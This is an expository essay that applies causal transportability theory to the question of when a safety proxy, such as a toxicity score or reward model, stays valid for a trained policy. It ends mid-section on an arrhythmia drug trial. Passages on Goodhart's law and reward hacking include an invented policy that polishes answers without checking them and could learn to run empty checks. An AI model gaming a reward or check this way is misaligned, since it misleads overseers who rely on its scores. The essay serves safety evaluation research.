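# When a safety proxy validated on one distribution can be trusted on the data a trained policy produces

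## Safety proxies and the data a trained policy produces

A safety proxy is a measurable score used in place of the safety outcome people care about, because that outcome is rare or is slow or expensive to observe. AI developers depend on such scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that true human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe. But a team usually checks a proxy on the behaviour of one system and then applies it to another, often one it has trained to score well on that proxy. Whether the check is still valid depends on how the two datasets differ. The theory of transportability, a branch of causal inference, studies such questions.

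Toxicity scores are a simple example of a safety proxy. Since 2017, Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run Perspective, a free service that scores a short text from 0 to 1. A higher score means readers are more likely to find the text toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. (The service ends on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.) Researchers have used Perspective to grade language models. Let X be the prompt, A the model's reply, M the Perspective score and Y the harm that the reply does to people. Nobody can track how every reply affects its readers, so M stands in for Y, the outcome of interest. Even validation studies don't measure Y directly. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) wrote that "we ultimately care about the impacts of LMs on people", but they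 used panels of human raters as a substitute for measuring those impacts.

A policy is a rule, often learned, that maps situations to behaviour. For example, a language model maps prompts to replies, and a clinic's protocol maps patients to treatments. The base policy is the one that produced the data used to validate the proxy.

### What validation establishes

To validate a proxy, a team collects cases, obtains both M and Y for each, and reports how well they agree, using a measure such as a correlation or, for a yes-or-no score, the share of cases classified correctly. Careful teams compute this figure on held-out data, which are cases not used to build the score. This guards against a score that has merely memorised its examples, but not against a change of population. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*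 that a held-out estimate holds for new cases from the same distribution but not after the distribution shifts. Random splitting can even hide a flaw, because the same artefact may appear in both halves of the data, as Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) observe in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*.

Perspective's scale depends on the distribution used to normalise it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not. On data like that, a score of 0.7 can mean a 70 percent chance that the text is toxic. Where only one text in twenty is toxic, the same score corresponds to a chance of about 11 percent, assuming that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same.

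A claim that a safety proxy is valid is incomplete unless it specifies the cases it covers. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that warrant belongs to a single bounded inference from a particular result to particular unobserved cases, never to a benchmark as such. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same argument about deployed systems, where the users and conditions of deployment define the population that an evaluation claim is about.

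### How a policy produces its own data

The policy-induced distribution is the distribution of situations, behaviour and outcomes that arises when a given policy acts. A new policy changes the behaviour in this distribution and often the situations too. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied tasks in which later observations depend on earlier actions. For instance, a learned driver that drifts towards the verge encounters views of the road that are absent from recordings of a good driver. They trained the policy to perform well on the observations that its own actions produce.

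Outcomes can also respond to a model's predictions. In the lending example of *Performative Prediction* (2020), a bank forecasts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Later work uses a distribution map, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as a function from a model's parameters to the data distribution observed after the model is deployed.

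Welbl and colleagues tested whether Perspective toxicity scores still matched human judgement after a policy changed. Their base policy was a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They made less toxic versions by removing high-scoring documents from the training text, filtering the model's output with a separate classifier, and steering the model's internal state during generation. For the base model, raters called texts toxic more often as the Perspective score rose. After strong detoxification, raters judged most of the texts that Perspective marked as likely toxic to be harmless. In the version with the most heavily filtered training text, 30.2 percent of the replies scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

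A safety classifier's flags can become less reliable when the mix of texts shifts, even if the classifier and the raters stay the same. In an invented example, a classifier flags 90 percent of abusive replies and 10 percent of harmless replies that mention a minority group. A model writes 1,000 abusive replies and 500 harmless ones. The classifier flags 900 and 50 of them, so a flag is right 95 percent of the time. Training then cuts the abusive replies to 20 and leaves the harmless ones at 500. The classifier now flags 18 and 50, so a flag on any single reply is right only about one time in four, even though the training succeeded in reducing abuse.

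### Measuring, choosing and training

How far the data move depends on how people use the score. If they only measure a finished policy by averaging M over its output, that policy may differ from the base policy, but nobody has optimized it for good scores. If they instead keep the candidate with the best score, that score tends to overstate the candidate's quality, because between two equally good candidates, the one whose score errs upwards is chosen.

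Training on the score applies much stronger optimization pressure, because an algorithm adjusts the policy over many steps to raise M. Wang and colleagues describe how the policy then moves toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's data, where the score extrapolates badly. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

The same validation score can predict a proxy's performance well in one use and poorly in another. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a test for reward models, the learned scores that stand in for human preferences when developers train language models. They had one language model write 16 answers to each question, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. A reward model's accuracy on the test correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it selected.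 Because all the answers came from a single language model, this figure describes only one policy's output. They then used 17 reward models to train policies. In this use, test accuracy gave a rough signal among the weak reward models but hardly separated the rest, and some of the top scorers did little for a policy from a different line of models.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly is always optimal for picking the best of several candidates, but can still be a worse training target than a less accurate one.

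Researchers often use one score for several purposes. Among the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 used Perspective to filter training text and 61 used it to evaluate language models. When both are done to the same model, the evaluation doesn't reveal the classifier's errors, because the model learns from text that the classifier passed and then does well on a test that the same classifier grades.

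### Causal diagrams

Working out what survives a change of policy takes a way to write down mechanisms. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that the older literature on generalising from studies consists mostly of "threats", lists of what may go wrong, and seldom states the conditions that would license a transfer. Their own method starts from a causal diagram, in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. Behind the arrows stands one equation per variable. Welbl and colleagues draw no such diagram, but their set-up fits a small one:

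```
x = f_X(u_X)          the prompt
a = f_A(x, u_A)       the reply
m = f_M(a, u_M)       the score
y = f_Y(x, a, u_Y)    the harm
```

The u terms cover everything else that matters, and the diagram treats them as independent of one another. The arrows are X → A, A → M, A → Y and X → Y. The main assumptions are that there is no arrow from X to M, because Perspective scores a text without its context, and none from M to Y, because a score does no harm if nobody acts on it.

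An intervention, written do(A = a), replaces the equation for A with a constant. Sending every user the same canned refusal is an intervention, but looking up refusals in old logs is not, because those mostly followed dangerous requests and went to an unusual set of users. A change of policy is a similar operation to an intervention. It replaces the function f_A with another function and, if the diagram is right, leaves the other three equations unchanged.

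Diagrams also show which variables carry information about which others. Information can travel along a path of arrows in either direction. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases that share its value, and doing so may block the path or open it.

| Pattern | Without conditioning | Conditioning on the middle variable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: X → A → M | open | blocks the path | An abusive prompt raises the score by drawing out an abusive reply. To someone who has the reply, the prompt adds nothing about the score. |
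| Common cause: M ← A → Y | open | blocks the path | An insult in the reply raises both score and harm. Among copies of one reply to one prompt, the two no longer vary together. |
| Common effect: insult → M ← identity term | blocked | opens the path | Either feature can raise the score. Among high-scoring replies, one with no identity term is likelier to contain an insult. |

Conditioning on a consequence of a common effect also opens the path between its causes. If a website hides high-scoring replies, insults and identity terms become associated in the same way when we study only the hidden replies.

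The general rule, called d-separation, is that two variables are independent given a set of variables, in every distribution the diagram can generate, if the set blocks every path between them. A set blocks a path if it contains a variable that is the middle of a chain or a common cause on that path, or if the path has a common effect that is outside the set and has no descendant in it.

In the toxicity diagram, conditioning on the reply A, with or without the prompt X, blocks every path between the score M and the harm Y. Both paths, M ← A → Y and M ← A ← X → Y, pass through A. Score and harm agree only because both depend on the text. Conditioning on M leaves the arrow from A to Y open, so a new f_A can change how much harm is done at a fixed score. The false positives that Welbl and colleagues found are an example. Selection diagrams, which add nodes to mark the mechanisms that may differ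 between two settings, turn this check for open paths into a general test.

### What one may conclude about a new policy

A team has labelled pairs of M and Y from the base policy, π₀, and wants to know what it can conclude about Y under the new policy, π₁. It may also have unlabelled scores from π₁, which are easy to collect because it only has to run the policy and score the output.

Without further assumptions, validating a proxy on replies from one policy, π₀, tells us very little about its accuracy on replies from a trained policy, π₁. Garg and colleagues proved a similar result for classifiers: even perfect knowledge of the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data does not determine accuracy on the target, unless assumptions about the shift specify how inputs relate to labels there. The same reasoning applies to a proxy. Suppose that under π₀ the proxy flags 20 percent of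 replies, and that 80 percent of the flagged replies and 5 percent of the others do harm, so the overall harm rate is 20 percent. If the proxy flags only 8 percent of replies under π₁, the new harm rate is still unknown, because the share of harmful replies in each group may have changed.

- If a flag means what it meant before (covariate shift), the new harm rate is 0.08 × 0.80 + 0.92 × 0.05, or 11 percent.
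- If harmful replies still draw a flag 80 percent of the time and harmless ones 5 percent (label shift), the new harm rate h solves 0.80h + 0.05(1 − h) = 0.08, which gives 4 percent.

Both answers fit everything the team has seen, and another million scores from π₁ would not show which is correct. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) makes the same point with two target distributions that differ only in their labels.

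Estimates can still be good where an assumption holds. Garg and colleagues proposed a method that infers accuracy from a classifier's confidence. In tests that covered corrupted images, rebuilt datasets and new subpopulations, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. Training a policy against a score causes a more severe shift, since it tends to concentrate behaviour where the score is wrong.

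How much we must assume also depends on what we want to conclude. Among ordinary conclusions, the level of Y, which is how much harm π₁ does on average, requires the strongest assumptions. The assumed relation between M and Y must be correct, at least on average, over the scores that π₁ actually gets.

To rank two policies, a proxy only has to identify which does less harm, so errors that affect both equally cancel out. The toxicity evidence is more favorable to this use of a proxy. Across the methods that Welbl and colleagues tried, average scores and average human ratings fell roughly together, even though the scores misjudged individual texts. They doubted that this would continue at the lowest scores, where little measured toxicity was left to remove. Ranking also requires scoring every policy with the same version of the proxy. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update,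 and Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring with a later version changed the order of 37 models on a toxicity benchmark.

A bound on rare severe harm is a claim that the probability of some very bad Y lies below a small number. Averages are hardly evidence for such a bound, because a policy can improve in both mean score and mean outcome while one reply in a million gets much worse. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out how much a clean test, one with no harmful replies, can show. A clean test of 520 prompts shifts the odds between harm rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent more than tenfold towards the lower rate. But it barely helps distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000, since the likelihood ratio is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or about 0.77. Even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds of a given rate against half that rate once the higher rate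 is below about 1.4 in 100,000. This arithmetic covers only sampling error, and Kaur separately requires that the test prompts represent deployment.

A graded score can help predict rarer failures than a count of failures can. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability that each query would elicit a given bad behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, which let the team forecast failures at up to a thousand times the query volume it had tested. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that such forecasts can fail when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the evaluation set lacks, because the highest scores in the test are then a poor guide to the highest scores in use. A forecast made on the base policy can fail even if the prompts stay the same, because the new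 policy's worst behaviour may have no counterpart in the base policy's data.

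## How a selection diagram shows whether a proxy transfers

Pearl and Bareinboim draw a selection diagram by starting from the causal diagram that the validation and target settings share. For each variable whose equation or distribution of background factors might differ between the settings, they add a selection node S with an arrow into that variable. S takes one value in the validation setting and another in the target setting.

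An analyst makes most of the assumptions in a selection diagram by leaving out S nodes. Leaving one off a variable means assuming that the same mechanism produces that variable in both settings. An analyst who had no idea how the settings compare would have to attach an S node to every variable, and then nothing learned in one setting could be used in the other.

### Los Angeles and New York

Pearl and Bareinboim's main example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures how a treatment A affects an outcome Y in each age group Z. The investigators want the average effect in New York, where people are older and nobody has run a trial. Suppose the cities differ only in age. The diagram then has the arrows Z → A, Z → Y and A → Y, plus one selection node, S → Z. No S node points at Y, so a sixty-year-old responds to the treatment in the same way in either city. Writing P for Los Angeles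 and P* for New York, the effect in New York is

```
P*(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | do(a), z) P*(z)
```

This is the reweighting formula. It averages the trial's age-specific effects over New York's age distribution, which a census can supply. Suppose the treatment cures 80 percent of people under fifty and 50 percent of older people. If 70 percent of Angelenos and 40 percent of New Yorkers are under fifty, the cure rate is 71 percent in Los Angeles and 62 percent in New York.

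A quantity is transportable if the source data and the observations from the target together determine its value in every model that fits the diagram. It is directly transportable if it has the same value in both settings, as the age-specific effects do here. It is trivially transportable if the target's data alone are enough to compute it. For a safety proxy, trivial transport usually means collecting fresh labels by measuring Y directly on the new policy's behaviour.

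Reweighting by Z is valid if Z is S-admissible. The test is to delete the arrows into A, as randomising the treatment would, and check whether Z and A together block every path from S to Y. Age passes because the only remaining path is S → Z → Y, which Z blocks.

The choice of formula can depend on facts that the data don't contain. In a variant of the example, the trial records language skills instead of age. Skills vary with age but affect neither the treatment nor the outcome, and their distribution differs between the two cities. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but learn languages younger, the Los Angeles average applies unchanged, and reweighting by skill would only introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the Los Angeles average may be wrong, and so may the skill-specific effects, since a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skills may be decades apart in age. Records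 of treatment, skill and outcome are equally consistent with both explanations.

### What completeness guarantees

Pearl and Bareinboim's simple criteria can miss some transportable effects. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives an algorithm that recognises these too. The algorithm breaks the target effect into factors. For each factor, it checks whether the source result carries over unchanged and, if not, whether the target's observational data determine it. Any formula the algorithm returns is correct, and it fails to return one only when none exists.

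When no formula exists, two models can both fit the diagram, match on all observational data from both settings and all experimental data from the source, and still give different effects in the target. The smallest diagram where this happens has an arrow A → Y, a hidden common cause U of A and Y, and a selection node S → Y. Let U be a fair coin flip, coded 0 or 1, and let A equal U unless someone intervenes. In the source, both models set Y to 1 when A and U differ, and to 0 otherwise. In the target, one model sets Y to 1 only when A and U are equal, while the other always sets Y to 1. Without intervention, A equals U, so Y is always 1 in the target under both models. But if an experimenter sets A to 1 there, Y is 1 half the time in the first model and always in the second.

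The guarantee holds only if the diagram is right, and it doesn't account for sampling error. It is also a worst-case result. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that further assumptions, such as that two causes don't interact, can justify transfers that the diagram alone can't.

### A trained policy as a soft intervention

Training a policy replaces the rule for choosing A with a new one that still depends on the situation, whereas do(A = a) fixes A at one value. *General Transportability of Soft Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) extends the theory to such changes, called soft interventions. These include deterministic rules and stochastic ones, which draw the action from a probability distribution that depends on other variables. A language model that samples a reply to a prompt is a stochastic rule.

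They proved that the effect of a new policy reduces to the effects of fixed actions. For a policy π₁ that sees a situation X and chooses behaviour A,

```
P*(y; π₁) = Σ_x Σ_a P*(x) π₁(a | x) P*(y | do(a), x)
```

The middle factor is the policy itself, which its developers can run as often as they like. The policy's effect is transportable if and only if the underlying fixed-action effects are transportable.

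The parts of such a formula can come from different sources. In one of Correa and Bareinboim's examples, a hospital planning a new two-stage treatment protocol takes the rate of a complication from one outside hospital and the survival rates from another. Each outside hospital differs from it in only one of those mechanisms, so it can supply the other. A team with validation data from several older policies can combine them in the same way. Pooling all the data risks "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas", as Pearl (2012) puts it in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*.

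Training replaces the rule for choosing the action A, so the selection diagram of a trained policy has at least the arrow S → A. Pearl and Bareinboim show that an S node pointing only at the action can be ignored when estimating the effect of a fixed action. For example, the same reply to the same user does the same harm whichever model wrote it. Validation data seldom come from a randomised experiment, but sampling a language model's replies is close to one, because only the prompt and a random draw determine the reply. Comparing different replies to the same prompt therefore shows their effects.

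The proxy's validation may still not carry over, because it measured P(y | m), the rate of harm among replies with score m, which is a statistical relation and not the effect of an action. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) treat such relations separately in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*. They ask whether the relation can be rebuilt from source data plus measurements of only some variables in the target. A safety team is in this situation because it can record prompts, replies and scores from the new policy but usually not Y.

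For P(y | m) to carry over unchanged, M must block every path from S to Y. With arrows A → M and A → Y, it doesn't, because the path S → A → Y never passes through M. The algebra shows where the policy π gets in:

```
P(y | m; π)    = Σ_x Σ_a P(y | x, a) P(x, a | m; π)
P(x, a | m; π) ∝ P(x) π(a | x) P(m | a)
```

Training changes the mix of prompts and replies that earn a given score m, but not the harm from each reply, P(y | x, a), or how each reply is scored, P(m | a). P(y | m) averages the harm over that mix, so it stays the same under every possible retraining only if all the replies that can earn the score m are equally harmful.

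Conditioning on the behaviour itself can fail to repair a proxy when the policy responded to something that nobody recorded. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) gives a medical example. A tool diagnoses lung cancer (Y) from chest pain (M) and aspirin use (A). Smoking causes cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, but it isn't in the records. Aspirin relieves chest pain. Hospitals differ only in how they prescribe, so S points only at A. The diagnosis still doesn't transfer, because the hospital's habits and the patient's smoking both affect aspirin use, and conditioning on it opens the path S → A ← smoking → Y. Dropping aspirin from the tool doesn't help, since chest pain is a consequence of aspirin use and conditioning on it opens the same path.

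Their solution is to predict from P(y | m, do(a)), which removes the prescribing rule from the calculation by treating the aspirin as assigned from outside. For a language model, it is simpler to record the prompt along with the reply. In the toxicity diagram, where the prompt X affects both the reply A and the harm Y, X and A together block every path from S to Y, but A alone does not.

### Testing four diagrams

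The same check gives different results depending on how people use the score and on where the score sits between behaviour and outcome. None of the diagrams below comes from a published case, and each includes only the variables it names.

| What changes | Diagram | Does M block S from Y? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone keeps only outputs whose score passes a threshold | S ← M ← A → Y | Yes |
| Training changes behaviour, and the score carries its whole effect on the outcome | S → A → M → Y | Yes |
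| Training changes behaviour, which affects score and outcome separately | S → A, with M ← A → Y | No |
| The scoring mechanism changes | S → M ← A → Y | No |

When someone filters outputs by score, the arrow points into S, because S now records which outputs passed. (Pearl and Bareinboim also reverse the arrow for the selection of cases.) Every path from S to Y first goes back through M, so a given score indicates the same chance of harm among the outputs that pass as it did before filtering. This argument requires a fixed threshold. If someone instead picks the highest-scoring of several replies to each prompt, whether a reply is selected also depends on the other replies' scores. The prompt affects both those scores and the harm, which creates a path from S to Y that avoids M. For example, a reply with a middling score may be selected only on difficult prompts, where even the best-scoring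 replies are often harmful.

A score captures the whole effect of behaviour on an outcome when it measures a step on the only causal route between them. Let A be how a self-driving car brakes, M its speed at impact and Y the injury to a pedestrian. If braking affects injury only through speed, then changing the braking policy doesn't change the injury expected at each speed. This no longer holds if something else influences both M and Y. Suppose heavily loaded vehicles brake less well and also cause worse injuries at any given speed. Once the policy learns to brake early, the vehicles that still hit someone at 30 miles an hour are mostly the heavy ones, so injuries at that speed get worse. Braking and load both affect impact speed, so conditioning on speed makes them statistically dependent. Pearl and Bareinboim apply their theory to a related medical case, the surrogate endpoint, where the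 treatment may also affect the outcome without acting through the marker.

Toxicity scores and harm to people are separate effects of the same words. Welbl and colleagues studied a case with this structure and found that, after heavy detoxification, most high-scoring outputs were false alarms.

A change in the scoring mechanism breaks the relation even if the policy stays the same. If a new version of a classifier adds 0.1 to every score, a text that scores 0.7 now would have scored 0.6 during validation. The relation still holds when M is itself the cause of Y. Better brakes change how braking affects impact speed, but a collision at 30 miles an hour does the same damage as before.

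If S points directly at Y, conditioning on recorded variables can't separate the two, because no variable lies between them. The team then needs fresh labels or a further assumption about how Y changed.

A failed test means that transfer isn't guaranteed, though the proxy may still transfer. Some model that fits the diagram gives a different P(y | m) in the target, but that model may not describe the real world. For example, the new policy may happen to keep the old mix of behaviour behind each score, or two changes may cancel out.

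### Polished answers

A small invented example shows the whole problem in numbers. A question-answering system checks half of its answers before giving them. It polishes 90 percent of the checked answers and 10 percent of the unchecked ones. Checked answers are right 90 percent of the time and unchecked answers 10 percent, and polish itself makes no difference to correctness. The proxy M is polish, and Y is whether the answer is right. A thousand answers from the base policy look like this:

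| | Polished | Unpolished |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | 450 answers, 405 right | 50 answers, 45 right |
| Unchecked | 50 answers, 5 right | 450 answers, 45 right |

Overall, 500 of the 1,000 answers are right. Of the 500 polished answers, 410 (82 percent) are right, so polish looks like a good proxy in validation. If the team selects on M alone, by keeping only the polished answers, users get answers that are right 82 percent of the time, as predicted.

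The team then trains a new policy and rewards it for polish, and it learns to polish every answer. Checking earns no reward, and the share of checked answers falls to 30 percent. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 are checked and 270 of those are right. Of the other 700, only 70 are right. Accuracy is 34 percent, compared with the 82 percent predicted from the validation data. The new policy is less accurate than the one it replaced, even though the share of polished answers has doubled.

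The share of polished answers that were checked fell from 90 percent under the base policy to 30 percent under the new policy. Checked answers are still right nine times in ten, and unchecked answers are no less reliable than before.

The repair is to record Z, whether the system checked the answer. The new policy changed two mechanisms, so S points both at Z and at M. But Z blocks the path S → Z → Y and also the path S → M ← Z → Y. It is S-admissible in the sense needed for a prediction, which is that conditioning on it separates S from Y. Reweighting gives the right figure:

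```
P*(right) = 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.34
```

This requires a log of the new policy's checks but no new correctness labels. It also assumes that a check is still the same thing as before. If the team starts to reward logged checks, the policy may learn to run empty ones, and then the 90 percent figure no longer applies. This change would appear in the diagram as an S node pointing at Y.

The same example shows why a failed test doesn't prove that transfer fails. Suppose the new policy polishes every answer and checks 90 percent of them. Its accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, as the polish score predicted. The diagram still has the same open path, but the prediction is right because the share of checked answers happens to match the old share among polished answers. A team that only needs the average prediction to be correct, a condition known as mean transport,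 can test for it with a modest number of fresh labels.

### Coverage

A transport formula may contain a probability that can't be estimated from the validation data. Coverage is the condition that whatever the new policy π₁ does also occurred often enough in those data. At a minimum, any behaviour that π₁ might produce in a situation must have had some chance of occurring there under π₀. Bareinboim and Pearl's lemma for proving that effects can't be transported includes a similar requirement, that every distribution be positive.

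A type of answer can have a positive chance of appearing under the base policy and still be too rare to be useful. Unchecked polished answers make up 5 percent of the base policy's output and 70 percent of the trained policy's. To represent the trained policy's output, each of these answers in the validation set needs a weight of 14, while each checked polished answer needs a weight of two thirds. The average squared weight is about 10. A common rule of thumb divides the sample size by that number, so 1,000 labelled answers from the base policy are about as informative as 100 from the trained policy. Squared weights are also used to compute the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and can bound the error of a transferred average.

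Assumptions can sometimes substitute for missing cases. Suppose the base policy had never polished an unchecked answer, so the validation data had no examples of the kind of answer the new policy mostly produces. The team could still use unchecked, unpolished answers in their place, because the diagram has no arrow from polish to correctness. If the diagram should have had that arrow, the estimate is wrong, and nothing in the validation data would show it.

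Coverage is hard to get for language models because two models rarely write the same long reply. The validation data therefore contain almost none of a new policy's exact replies, so teams have to group replies by coarser features such as "checked". Coarse features are easy to cover, but they are more likely to leave a path open between S and Y, because replies within a group may differ in ways that training can exploit. Finer features close more paths but leave fewer labelled cases in each group. A learned model can estimate P(y | x, a) for texts outside its training data, but that estimate is another proxy with its own region of sparse data.

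### Goodhart's law on the diagram

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail under Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The paper doesn't include selection diagrams for these, but each type can be matched to one.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model adds random error to the goal, so selecting high scores also selects errors that raise the score. If the goal Y and the error both follow a standard normal distribution and M is their sum, cases with a score of 2 have an average outcome of only 1. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the one effect that nobody can avoid with an imperfect measure. On the diagram it is selection on M alone, which passes the test. A calibration function, meaning the expected outcome at each score as learned from labelled data, already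 gives 1 for a score of 2, so the shortfall would surprise only someone who treated the score as the outcome.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes cases into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can stand. No arrow from S has to change, because the same function connects the reading to the damage in both mild and violent weather, but the team fitted it to mild weather and then extrapolated. A diagram can't reveal this failure of coverage because diagrams show which variables depend on which and don't show where the data lie.

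Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. A teacher who coaches pupils in test-taking changes a shared cause of their scores on two tests, and the scores then correlate less. The selection diagram shows this as S → A, with M and Y as separate effects of A. A teacher who alters the marks manipulates the metric, shown as S → M. Manheim and Garrabrant add the case of an intervention somewhere between the goal and the measure. If fire is the outcome and an alarm is the proxy, a fan that clears the smoke silences the alarm while the fire still burns. The polish policy combines the first two cases. It manipulates the metric by polishing answers whether or not it has checked them, and it changes a shared cause by checking less.

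Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. It has no distinctive place on the diagram, because the agent works by selecting cases or by changing A or M, which can also happen without an adversary. But an adversary looks for ways to make the proxy fail. In one version, it starts to vary a cause of the metric that was constant or unobserved when the regulator studied the system, so the S node belongs on a variable that the analyst left off the diagram.

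In a LessWrong post based on a colleague's ideas, Mateusz sorts the same four types by whether the decision maker was wrong about the diagram's arrows, functions or random components. Extremal Goodhart is an error about a function, and causal Goodhart is an error about the arrows. Mateusz argues that every Goodhart problem comes from misunderstanding causal relations. But Manheim and Garrabrant think causal Goodhart requires no misunderstanding, because the intervention itself changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal.

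The two positions are about different things. Someone who knew every number in the polish example would still see the link between polish and correctness collapse after training, as Manheim and Garrabrant say. But that person would have predicted the 34 percent and wouldn't have chosen polish as the reward. The misunderstanding, rather than the collapse itself, leads people to trust a bad proxy.

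### Bounds when transport fails

The classical theory either produces a formula or fails. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, observe that this gives practitioners no answer in two common situations, when no formula exists and when the target hasn't produced any data yet. With partial transportability, the analyst instead reports a range, from the lowest to the highest value that the target quantity takes across all models that fit the diagram and the available data.

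In the polish example, suppose the team knows that the new policy polishes everything but has no log of its checks. The policy might check none of its answers or all of them, so its accuracy lies between 10 and 90 percent. If a quick audit shows that it checks between 25 and 40 percent of its answers, the range narrows to 30 to 42 percent. The team can then reject the new policy without knowing its exact accuracy, because the base policy was right half the time.

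Felekis and colleagues use a different method to get an interval. They assume a limit on how far the target's mechanisms can shift from the source's, learn a single map from one causal model to the other, and convert the map's worst-case error into bounds. On synthetic data and a real ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true value once the assumed limit was as large as the actual shift. Some of the general intervals were too wide to be useful, but an added assumption about the direction of the shift made them several times narrower. The limit is hard to choose for a trained policy because validation data from the base policy don't show how far training will shift the new one.

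Bounds can also guide where to collect new data. Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, studied an agent that must find the best action in a new setting by trial and error. Their algorithm uses source data to estimate or bound each action's reward before the agent tries anything. They proved that the total reward lost to poor choices grows more slowly than the number of rounds, with an upper bound that depends on how informative the source data are. A safety team could likewise collect new labels for the kinds of behaviour where the bounds are furthest apart.

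### When nobody knows the true diagram

All of these verdicts depend on which arrows someone chose to omit, and in practice nobody knows the true diagram. Standard tests can catch wrong diagrams that conflict with the data, but some wrong diagrams fit the data, because, as Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge, two settings can look statistically identical while their mechanisms differ. They also concede in their later paper that knowing where two settings differ is more demanding than knowing the causal structure of either one.

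Pearl and Bareinboim reply that anyone who transfers a result already relies on such knowledge. They write that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Listing threats to validity makes a researcher look careful, while stating an assumption invites people to imagine how it might fail. Pearl and Bareinboim still want researchers to state licensing assumptions, the conditions that would justify the transfer if they held. Even when knowledge is incomplete, the analysis identifies what one would need to know and how much the conclusion depends on it.

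This answers the objection that diagrams add new assumptions. It doesn't make the assumptions true, and a neat drawing may lead readers to trust a guess more than they should. The reply is most convincing when a critic can investigate the stated assumption. For example, a critic can investigate whether training changed what a logged check consists of, but has little to work with when told only that the classifier was validated on held-out data.

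A trained policy is also an easier case than two cities, because the developers made the main change themselves and know that S points at A. They still need to find out whether S points anywhere else. A cautious team can start with S nodes on X, M and Y as well, and remove each one only when it has a reason to. To remove the node on M, it can run old replies through the current scorer and see whether the scores match the original ones. To remove the node on X, it can compare the prompts that users send to the old and new models. The node on Y takes the most work to check, because the team must measure the outcome in the new setting.

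Even a capable learned evaluator may not remove the need for the causal knowledge in a selection diagram. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent's decisions stay close to optimal across a large set of shifts in the environment, one can use them to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the process that generates the data. The reconstruction becomes exact as the decisions become optimal. An evaluator that robust would therefore have had to learn the causal facts that a diagram encodes. The theorem covers only decisions that don't influence the environment, such as classifying an image, so it doesn't apply to a score that developers use as a training target, which changes the behaviour it is later used to judge.

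## Surrogate endpoints in drug trials

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a drug trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, such as tumour shrinkage in place of survival. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) gives the main reason for using one, which is that a trial that counts a common or early event can be smaller or shorter than one that waits for a rare or late event. Let A be the treatment, M the surrogate, Y the outcome and X the patient's condition. Prescribing a new drug is a change of policy, and the surrogate may not have the same relationship to the outcome under the new drug as it did before.

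### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra, early heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, describe these beats as a risk factor for cardiac death that doctors often treated with drugs. The beats predicted death independently of how well the left ventricle worked, so they were more than a sign of a weak heart. Many of these patients die suddenly when the rhythm of the ventricles breaks down, so it seemed that suppressing the extra beats would save some of them.

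Nobody had shown that it did. According to Wiki Journal Club, studies in the 1970s and 1980s were too small to settle the question. US regulators approved flecainide, one of the drugs, in 1985 for a different and more serious rhythm disorder. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that early safety data already linked the drug to new arrhythmias, especially in people with heart disease.

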